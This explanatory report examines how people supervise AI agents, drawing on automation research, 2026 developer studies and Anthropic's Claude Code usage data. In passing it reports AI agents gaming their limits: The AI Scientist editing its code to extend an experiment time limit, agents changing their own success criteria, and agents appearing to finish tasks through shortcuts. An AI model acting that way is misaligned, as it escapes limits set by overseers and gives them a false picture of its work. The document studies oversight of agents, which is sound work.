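# Workload and skill of people who supervise AI agents during early adoption

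## Background: from doing a task to supervising a machine that does it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps towards a goal. A chatbot that only returns text is not an agent in this sense, because somebody else has to act on the text. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same one because tool use leaves records that researchers can count.

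A woman who books travel for her team used to search for flights, compare them with the budget, fill in the booking form and send round the itinerary. Now she types in the dates, the city and a price limit, and an AI agent does the rest. She reads the result, notices that the flight lands two hours' drive from the meeting, and tells the agent to try again. Next time, she names the airport at the start. She has become a supervisor, the person who instructs, monitors, reviews and corrects an agent's work, whatever their job title. Her firm is in early adoption, the period in which agents already do much of a task but people still check the results and working practices are not settled. For instance, the firm has not decided whether she must check every booking or only the expensive ones.

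By the 1970s, engineers and psychologists were already studying people who oversaw autopilots, power stations and remote-controlled machines. Much of their vocabulary also applies to supervising AI agents.

### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the term supervisory control for work in which a person directs and monitors an automated system instead of doing the task by hand. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a two-day workshop of nine experts, defines it more precisely. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop. Closing a loop means repeatedly measuring something, comparing it with a target and acting on the difference, as a thermostat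 does with room temperature. In manual control, the person closes that loop. A supervisor works in an outer loop, checking whether the thermostat has the right target and still works. Sheridan and Hennessy liken the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff. The comparison suits an agent taking instructions in English better than it suited most control computers in 1984.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five steps: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. As Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) explain them in *The Work Behind Delegation*, planning means working out what the system can do and settling the goals, constraints and overall strategy. In teaching, the supervisor turns the plan into instructions. Monitoring means watching the system run and judging whether it is on course. The supervisor intervenes by revising the instructions or taking more direct control, and learns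 by reviewing what happened so as to plan better.

Two loops connect the steps. The short one goes from intervening back to teaching, as when the travel booker tells the agent to try a different airport. The long one goes from intervening through learning to the next plan, as when she includes the airport in her next request. Because of these loops, effort at one step changes the workload at another. For example, saving a minute on the instruction can lead to ten minutes of correction.

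The number of steps varies by source. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, listed six, including a separate step between monitoring and intervening for discovering that the machine has failed or finished. A later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) also has six, but it replaces teaching with programming, and its extra step is diagnosing problems. Park and colleagues identified seven in their study of developers working with coding agents.

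They revised it partly because the machines Sheridan had in mind mostly carried out goals or instructions that a person had specified, whereas a coding agent decides much of how to do the task. An autopilot holds the altitude the pilot sets, but a coding agent told to repair a login page chooses which files to open, which cause to pursue and which lines to rewrite. Its supervisor then has to judge choices that she did not make and may not have seen.

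### Levels and stages of automation

The supervisor's remaining work depends on how much the machine does. The best-known scale for grading this comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. The ten-level scale has since been used much more widely. In the version that later authors usually give, the computer offers no help at level 1, lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts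 without reference to the person.

Much of the practical argument about supervising agents concerns the narrow range from level 5 to level 7. An agent that asks before each command is at level 5. Under auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking permission for each step, it is at level 7, or at level 8 if the user has to open a log to find out what happened.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, meaning how much of it the machine does instead of the person, because a single scale cannot show which part of a job the machine has taken over. The researchers wanted an objective basis for deciding which stages to automate and how far. They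 thought the choice important because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Three familiar kinds of software differ considerably in how far they automate each stage.

| | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | Reads the words on the page | Compares them with a dictionary | Offers a few corrections | Left to the writer, unless autocorrect is on |
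| Drafting assistant | Reads the request and whatever the user attaches | Interprets the request and the material | Produces one full draft | Left to the user, who edits and sends it |
| Coding agent | Searches the code, reads error messages, runs tests | Works out a likely cause | Selects a repair, with many smaller choices on the way | Edits files and runs commands, with or without permission |

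The first column matters about as much to the supervisor as the last, where the difference is more obvious. A person who pastes three documents into a drafting assistant knows what the draft is based on, but one who sends a coding agent into a large body of code may not know which files it opened. She then has to work out what information the agent used before she can judge its decision.

Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters which stage of a task is automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (*Ergonomics*, 1999) describes a study in which thirty people ran a simulated control task with different divisions of labour between person and computer. Automating the execution of the task helped most while everything worked, but it hurt recovery when the automation failed. A simulator study of thirty people is weak evidence about office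 work. Still, the result is worrying because execution is the stage that distinguishes agents from earlier assistants.

Stages of automation are separate from stages of adoption, which describe how far an organisation has come in using a tool, from a few curious individuals, through a pilot project, to ordinary use with rules about who checks what. A council office whose clerks have all used a spell-checker for twenty years has fully adopted a tool with very little automation. A law firm where two associates are trying out an agent that files documents by itself has barely begun to adopt a tool that is highly automated at all four stages. A rise in the number of people who use agents is therefore not by itself evidence that they let the agents do more unsupervised.

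### Bainbridge's argument

Sheridan's steps describe the supervisor's job but don't cover whether a person can do it well. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, took up that question in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper that researchers still cite. She wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge begins with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and want to remove them from the system. But the operator still has to do whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. The new job is then an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. Automation can also make the hard parts of the job harder by taking away the easy parts. She sorts the leftover tasks into watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

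Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown, by her account, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but someone must then notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator who has seen the equipment run well for a long time will not check it closely. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but operators could copy down figures without taking them in.

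A worse difficulty is that the operator is monitoring a computer the company installed because it does the job better, weighing more variables and working faster. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge more generally whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task impossible. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see how that judgement can be a reliable check on them.

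Taking over from a machine requires skills that watching it does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way, because people best remember what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but a supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this. Since the need to take over usually means that something is wrong, the operator needs more skill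 and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

The loss of skill can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Early adoption of AI agents is similar, because many of the people reviewing agents' code in 2026 learned to program by writing code themselves. How well they catch mistakes is little evidence of how well their successors will.

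She also cites a study in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work. She describes the operators' job as both very boring and very responsible. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process back to manual. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in training their operators.

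This argument draws on other people's studies, most of them of machines that a person must steer in real time. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited it three decades later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three technology-dependent fields to find out where the ironies persisted.

Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to AI agents better than others. Her point about vigilance assumes a system that rarely fails, so it doesn't fit an agent that gets one booking in ten wrong. The supervisor of such an agent has to find mistakes scattered through plausible work, which is tiring in a different way from watching a dial that rarely moves. Time pressure is usually weaker too. A reactor fault needs a prompt response, whereas a proposed change to a program can be left until the morning, and Bainbridge thought that people without time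 pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her point about practice applies almost completely, since it requires only that the supervisor has stopped doing the task. Her point about vigilance will also apply more as agents become more reliable.

### Adoption in 2026

About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, according to *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in health care and life sciences, retail, finance and property, and manufacturing. That figure covers any use of AI, including typing a question into a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about the use of agents. Where the companies had brought in generative AI, professional and technical staff were increasingly overseeing and analysing a process they used to carry out by hand. The study calls this supervisory control, a term from older research. The jobs differed considerably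 in quality. Some people interpreted results and traced faults, while others had the tedious work of reading through what a machine had written.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology professionals in 177 countries about their use of AI agents (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). The share using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, and the share using them daily rose from 14% to 37%. Yet 63% rarely or never let an agent complete a task without human intervention, 60% said that agents could not make unapproved changes to their systems, and 82% worried about accuracy. The survey covers individual technology workers, so 59% is not the share of firms that use agents, and the figure for the whole economy is very probably lower. The figure for technology workers may well have risen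 since the survey came out in June.

Records of agents' actions also suggest that people often supervise them. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, the single actions that an agent takes through a tool, from customers who build on its models through its public programming interface (API). A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This figure is uncertain because Anthropic had its own model classify the calls from limited context, and customers may review work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

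Nearly half of those calls, in data from late 2025 and early 2026, came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The sample overstates the lead somewhat because it counts actions, so a coding job with dozens of small file edits weighs more than a job that an agent finishes in two steps. It also covers only one supplier. Still, software engineers were the first to build and use agents on any scale, so most knowledge about supervising agents comes from watching these engineers work.

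Software work is also unusually easy to study. Most teams handle each code change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before the change is merged, and the system records who proposed it, who commented and how long approval took. Few other occupations keep such detailed records. Programmers can also run automatic tests on much of an agent's work before anyone reads it, which the travel booker cannot do with an itinerary or a lawyer with a memo. Findings from software may therefore make supervision look like less work than it will be in fields where careful reading is the only way to check the output.

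## What supervisors do, and how it changes with experience

Park and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers supervising their usual coding agents on their own projects. Each developer brought a task that would fit into about 40 minutes, such as fixing errors in a trading program or moving a blog to a different database. They talked aloud as they worked, and afterwards each drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers used the diagrams and recordings to identify seven supervision activities: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, making manual fixes and updating assets.

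No new activity appeared in the later sessions, so the list is probably fairly complete for short programming tasks. Projects that last for weeks may involve other activities. The researchers showed participants Sheridan's five steps before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the diagrams more like his scheme.

### One task, from plan to review and back

Suppose a developer wants a delete button on a dashboard of customer records. She starts by writing a plan that describes the situation, what the agent has to build, such as a button only managers can use, and what it must leave alone, such as the login code. Sheridan's supervisor would then have to turn the plan into commands, but the developer can skip that step because the agent works directly from ordinary language. One participant remarked that the planning was itself the teaching. Before handing the plan over, she may ask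 the agent to criticise it and then revise it several times.

The agent starts work, and for a few minutes she monitors it by reading its reasoning and its changes to the files. If she saw that it had misunderstood the whole job, she would stop it and go back to the plan. Nothing looks odd, so she turns to something else. Park and colleagues call this waiting, and participants insisted that it was separate from monitoring. Some used the time to plan another task or supervise another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Participants often switched between monitoring and waiting during a single run.

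When the agent finishes, she reviews the result. The automatic tests pass, but when she tries the button herself, she finds that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's past orders, which the accounts department needs. Her plan didn't cover orders, so the agent guessed. One participant said that guesses like this only become visible at the review.

She can now teach, which at this point means sending a follow-up instruction to keep the orders. The agent goes back to work while she monitors or waits, and then she reviews again. She could also make the correction by hand, as participants did when a change was small or when they expected more prompting to take longer. Here she leaves the orders to the agent, corrects the button's wording herself, and then checks both.

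Once she is satisfied, she may add a line to the project's instruction file saying that deleting a customer must never delete orders. This is an example of updating assets, which participants did not do after every task. Sheridan's supervisor learned from experience and remembered the lesson, while this supervisor writes it in a file that the agent will read at the start of the next job.

Park and colleagues then used the seven activities to sort what developers wrote in 102 Reddit threads between May and August 2026. They marked 1,114 passages in the first 30 threads they coded.

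| Activity | Nearest step in Sheridan's list | What usually comes next | Passages in 30 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan, and the first round of teaching | Monitor or wait | 204 |
| Monitor | Monitor | Wait, review or a new plan | 73 |
| Wait | No direct equivalent | Monitor or review | 74 |
| Review | Part of monitor | Teach, manual fix, update assets or a new task | 366 |
| Teach | Teach, after an intervention | Monitor or wait | 127 |
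| Manual fix | Intervene | Review | 40 |
| Update assets | Learn | The next plan | 230 |

About a third of the passages concern reviewing what an agent produced, and only 7% concern monitoring it as it works. These counts reflect what developers find worth writing about, which isn't the same as how they spend their time. The researchers also picked the threads with the most discussion of supervision. Still, the roughly fivefold difference suggests that supervising an agent is not mainly watching it work.

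### How planning changes the review

In the example, one missing sentence in the plan led to a second round of work. Many developers on Reddit tried to avoid this by putting more effort into the plan. They told the agent what to do and what not to do, and listed the files it could change. One recommended defining "done" in one line, for example that a certain test passes and nothing outside a certain file changes. Some had the agent interview them until it had no questions left, and others had a model from one company write the plan and a model from another company criticise it.

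With a plan like this, the developer can do much of the review by comparing the agent's changes with the plan. She can quickly see whether the agent touched a file that was not on the list, and she can treat any extra feature as a fault even if it looks useful. Without a plan, she has to decide what the agent should have done while she reads code she didn't write.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and heard much the same. The developers split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, so each change affected fewer files. One sometimes wrote the central few lines of code himself and had the agent build the rest around them.

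When planning work for an agent, the interviewees could not always tell how much detail it needed, or when explaining a task had become more work than doing it. One kept specifying the programming language even though it seemed obvious. Another found that a high-level plan produced high-level code. When asked to plan a journey from X to Y with a stop at T, the agent built only those three points into the program, whereas a human programmer would have seen that the length of the stop should be adjustable.

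Developers who plan heavily say it saves them a lot of work, and report agents that ran for days without interruption and jobs that needed no correction. These developers chose to post about their methods, and neither group of researchers measured the time spent on corrections. The tasks that are easiest to plan may also be the easiest to review. Park and colleagues list the effect of planning on later correction as something still to test. Planning probably has some effect, but its size is unknown.

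### Rules of thumb

Of the 17 interviewees, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All the interviewees used agents at least weekly, and most used them daily. They began overseeing an agent before they gave it a task. Some kept lists of things it must never delete, while others left the default settings unchanged.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and the rest skimmed it. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Developers noticed trouble through rough signs, such as a run taking unusually long, and correcting the agent halfway often failed. One said he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. The developers in Park's study monitored the agent more readily, but a researcher was watching them and asking them to think aloud, so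 the interviews may be closer to what people do alone.

Reviewing the finished work took more effort, partly because each correction required another full review. In the delete button example, the developer has to check more than whether the orders survived, because the agent may have changed something else while saving them. The interviewees also understood the agent's code less well than their own. One spent a long time looking for the right place to change a font size. How thoroughly they reviewed depended on the job. One developer read every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent work freely on a demo prototype.

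The interviewees relied on rules of thumb to get through the agent's output. They often treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done, because the plan was much shorter than the code. This works only if the agent follows the plan, but developers on Reddit complained about agents that changed their own criteria or added work nobody had asked for. Interviewees also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked wrong.

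Passing tests counted as proof that the code was correct. One interviewee thought that with perfect tests nobody would need to read the code. But several pointed out that the method is only as good as the tests. The delete button, for example, passed its tests because none of them covered orders. They added that if the agent also writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code.

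The riskiest habit was trusting the agent on unfamiliar work, where developers were least able to spot its errors. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted that he could not judge the language well. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, although two models can make the same mistake.

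Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, rather than as laziness. They are probably right about the motive, but their interviews can't show how many errors got through. The interviewees were also heavy users at well-funded companies who delegated small tasks. People who delegate a day's work at once may need different habits.

### Law, health care and laboratories

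Evidence from outside software is thinner. *Humans in the Loop* draws on dozens of interviews between 2023 and 2025, often with managers and seldom with the people whose work had changed. It covers generative AI in general, not just agents. The MIT researchers note that supervisory control may be new to workers in law and health care. Some customer service workers now oversee customers' conversations with a bot instead of talking to customers themselves. The researchers found no consistent effect on skill. Some tools reduced the knowledge a task required, while others required the supervisor to know as much as before or more.

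A lawyer would probably plan, review and correct an agent's work much as a programmer does, but without automatic tests she could not use all the same rules of thumb. Anthropic thinks trust in agents may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance for this reason.

Scientists have to check how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, carried out for the research institute Data & Society. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists give agents ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis or plotting a graph. They run the agents under fixed conditions and study the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously. In several cases an agent seemed to have completed a task, but a closer look revealed a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed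 reference. Passi also worked on the Microsoft interviews, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The company Sakana AI built a system called The AI Scientist to carry out whole research projects, and gave its experiments a time limit. When an experiment ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A supervisor who checked only whether the experiment had finished would have missed this.

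Passi and Singh argue that supervisors can step in effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. The laboratory team's job is to find out where agents fail, so other workplaces would find its level of scrutiny hard to match. A biologist with a deadline, for example, would probably look for failures less carefully.

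### Auto-approve and interruptions

Anthropic's early 2026 study can show how people change over hundreds of sessions, which interviews and short observations can't, at least for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers could follow whole sessions and measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. To study the effects of experience, they looked at people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Other figures compare dates or cover only Anthropic's own staff.

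| Measure | From | To | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions, and users at 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Users with around 10 sessions, and more experienced users |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds | Several months to early 2026 |
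| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | October 2025 and January 2026 |

The steady median makes it unlikely that people in general were leaving agents alone for much longer. The growth was in rare, very long turns. Anthropic notes that these lengthened smoothly, without jumping when it released new models, which suggests that users' habits and ambitions also contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. The AI newsletter Latent Space reported a rebound when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model, so better models probably also matter.

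Anthropic attributes the rise in both auto-approve and interruptions to experienced users supervising differently, though not necessarily less. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

Whether experienced users supervise less depends heavily on how carefully people read the approval prompts. In a hypothetical 100 turns, with the agent running 20 commands in each, a new user who approves everything by hand answers 2,000 prompts and interrupts 5 turns, while an experienced user on full auto-approve answers none and interrupts 9. The experienced user is supervising far less if the new user read every prompt, but may be supervising more if the new user clicked through them without reading.

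Later data suggest that people often approve prompts without checking them closely. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts. That rate is weak evidence by itself, since most commands are harmless. But the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding job and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less about damaging it. Even so, people who give up step-by-step approval probably lose much less supervision than one would expect from the number of prompts.

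Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rejected plan may be one round of revision. But they fit Park and colleagues' observation that developers pay attention where one decision determines much of the later work.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it seems. Of 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic analysed, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had already received enough help. This breakdown doesn't separate new users from experienced ones, so the additional interruptions could come partly from impatience. Auto-approve and interruption rates were also averaged separately, so the extra interruptions may have come from the many sessions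 that experienced users still ran without full auto-approve.

Agents sometimes stop on their own to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Experienced users may therefore rely on the agent to ask when it needs input. However, Anthropic does not claim that Claude stops at the right moments, and an agent that is confidently wrong is unlikely to ask.

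### Who becomes an experienced user

The people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users at the start. Someone who joined on the first eligible day would have needed about five sessions a day, weekends included, to get there before Anthropic published the study. That is a lot even for a tool that, as Anthropic later reported, its average user spends 20 hours a week with. People who dislike supervising agents, or whose agents kept making mistakes, probably stopped much earlier. Those who stayed may have been more willing to auto-approve from their first week. The published curves don't show how much of the change comes from people changing their habits and how much from other users leaving. Researchers could test this by following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th.

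The default setting also explains some of the rise in auto-approve. Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise, so part of the rise is people finding the setting they wanted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more generally that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capability. The default can also explain some of the interruptions, because a user who approves each action can object by refusing a prompt, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction even if they supervised the same way as before.

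Anthropic's staff intervened less over time, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models, better instructions or less attention could each explain the drop in interventions. The drop is compatible with the rise in interruptions among customers, because the staff figure counts interventions per session over several months, while the customer figure counts interrupted turns at different levels of experience.

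Anthropic sells the product it is studying, and it used its own model, Claude, to judge how difficult the tasks were, whether they succeeded and why people interrupted. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the customers' conversations by hand. The auto-approve and interruption rates should be more reliable because they come from settings and recorded events, though they don't measure whether users were looking at the screen.

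### Matching trust to reliability

Users who supervise less may be right to, because a more reliable agent needs less checking. John Lee and Katrina See developed this idea in *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on when people rely on machines. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People rely on a machine where it fails if they trust it too much, and do work it could have done if they trust it too little. Lee and See call how closely trust follows differences in capability its resolution. A supervisor with poor resolution trusts an agent about equally to rename a file and to redesign a payment system. *How is this time different?*, from the MIT group behind *Humans in the Loop*, includes calibrating trust among the principles from older automation that still apply.

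By this standard, the rise in auto-approve from 20% to over 40% could be good or bad. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often the agent made serious mistakes on the same users' tasks. Anthropic thinks that people generally trust agents too little. It cites its staff's results and an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic concedes that this figure is not directly comparable with the length of a turn. An agent that fails half the time on such tasks also needs somebody to check its work.

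Some supervisors can tell fairly well which work an agent will get right. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees had learned what the agent nearly always got right and what it got wrong. The developer who trusted an agent in a language he barely knew is an example of the opposite. It is hard to tell from Anthropic's figures whether customers who build on its models check the work most likely to fail. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks fail more often, this would suggest that people are checking the wrong ones, but approving every step of a long task is impractical, and the figures leave out any later review.

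Complacency, or checking an agent less often than its reliability warrants, remains a serious possibility. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Letting an agent act without asking is reasonable in a sealed test environment but reckless on a system with live customer data, and the figures do not separate the two cases.

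There is stronger evidence that experienced users supervise differently than that they supervise at least as much as new users. They move away from approving individual steps, and the interviews and observations suggest that much of their remaining effort goes into the plan and the finished work. None of these studies measured how closely they look at either.

The comparison will also be hard to repeat, because Anthropic has changed the mode new users start in. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans run in auto mode unless the user has set a different default. In auto mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the program goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Beginners on these plans no longer spend their first weeks approving commands one by one. Those approvals gave weak protection, but they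 may have taught people what an agent does between the request and the result. It is not yet clear whether beginners will learn this equally well from plans and finished work.

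## How many agents one person can supervise

A supervisor has time to look after another agent while the first one works, as some of the developers in Park and colleagues' study did. Researchers call the number of agents or machines one person can keep working at once fan-out. Roboticists worked out a formula for it in the early 2000s, when they hoped that one operator could run a team of robots. The formula needs only two measurements and explains much about what limits a supervisor, but probably overestimates fan-out for AI agents.

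### The fan-out formula

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long such a machine works acceptably well without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it. The person usually spends most of that time thinking, because they have to find out what went wrong and decide what to do before typing a command. With an AI agent, interaction time also includes reading the result.

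The two times together make one cycle. Olsen and Goodrich call the part of the cycle that needs the person the attention demand:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If every agent makes the same demand, the person runs out of time when the demands add up to 1. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

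If an agent works usefully for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, it takes up a fifth of its supervisor's time, so she can run five agents. While the first agent works alone for 20 minutes, she can give four others 5 minutes each. The "+ 1" counts the first agent.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same idea to work out how an operator could spend the free time on other tasks or more robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood rearranged the equation to calculate interaction effort from measurements of fan-out and how long robots stayed active. This avoids having to guess when an operator is thinking about a robot.

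A high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next tree. Faster AI agents have the opposite effect. If a new model does the 20 minutes of work in 10, fan-out drops from five to three. The supervisor still needs 5 minutes for each result, so she can handle at most 12 results an hour with either model. To get more done, she has to spend less time on each result, or each result has to accomplish more.

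### Waiting and re-orientation

A supervisor with five such agents is busy every minute, and the formula works only if each agent needs her just as she finishes with the last one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for a person. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Their formula is:

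fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Interaction time already includes re-orientation, the time a person needs to remember what a machine was doing and what it needs. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure re-orientation separately, because a cursor movement shows which drone an operator has selected but not when the operator understands its problem.

Suppose that each cycle in the earlier example adds 3 minutes of waiting in the queue and 2 minutes of re-orientation. Re-orientation raises interaction time to 7 minutes, and the waiting time brings the denominator to 10, so fan-out falls from five to three.

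This limit is cautious, because a waiting agent doesn't use any of the supervisor's time. Three agents that each take 7 minutes out of 30 keep her busy 70% of the time. Several studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that operators perform significantly worse above that level. The formula's weakness is that queueing time depends on how many agents are competing for the same person, so it can't be looked up beforehand.

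### Why queues grow quickly

If a reviewer takes an average of 10 minutes to review an item and receives three items an hour at random times, she is busy half the time. Yet an average item takes 20 minutes from arrival to completed review, because some items arrive while she is working on another. At five items an hour, the average rises to 60 minutes.

For a single reviewer, the standard formula for the average time in hours from an item's arrival to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (items she can review per hour − items that arrive per hour). If she can review six items an hour and three arrive, the average is 1 ÷ (6 − 3), or 20 minutes. If five arrive, it is 1 ÷ (6 − 5), or an hour. The average time triples when arrivals rise by two thirds because her spare capacity falls from three items an hour to one.

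| Items arriving per hour | Share of time she is busy | Average number waiting or under review | Average time from arrival to completed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 5 | 60 minutes |
| 5.5 | 92% | 11 | 120 minutes |

At six items an hour the queue grows without limit, even though on paper she can review six.

The formula assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the averages would be 15 minutes at three items an hour and 35 minutes at five. Agents that produce changes of similar size would therefore keep the queue shorter, even with the same total amount of reading.

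The model also assumes that items keep arriving however long the queue is, which is realistic for a reviewer who serves a whole team. One person's own agents usually stop until she gets to them. If the five agents in the earlier example do this, and working and review times vary randomly, each agent waits an average of about 6 minutes per cycle, and the five produce just under 10 results an hour instead of the 12 they would produce without waiting. Three agents would produce between 6 and 7. Adding the fourth and fifth agents still increases output, but the agents spend more of their time idle, so fan-out is better thought of as a region of diminishing returns than as a hard limit.

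The order in which a supervisor answers agents also matters. If a 2-minute question and a 20-minute review arrive together, answering the question first delays the review by 2 minutes, while doing the review first delays the question by 20. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modeled a harder version of this problem. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search for it, ask their shared supervisor, or do work that doesn't depend on it. They proved that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always best, because the best order depends on all the questions waiting. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since the answer can arrive while it works.

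One proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced a combined measure of delay, searching and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask the supervisor a question. However, the simulated supervisor always answers correctly and takes the same time over every question, so the savings for a real supervisor could easily be smaller.

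### The limit on speed

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, including three hours of planning and review. If an agent does the rest and the planning and review still take three hours, the task can become at most about 3.3 times faster, even if the agent works instantly. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would already make it 2.7 times faster, cutting it to 3.7 hours.

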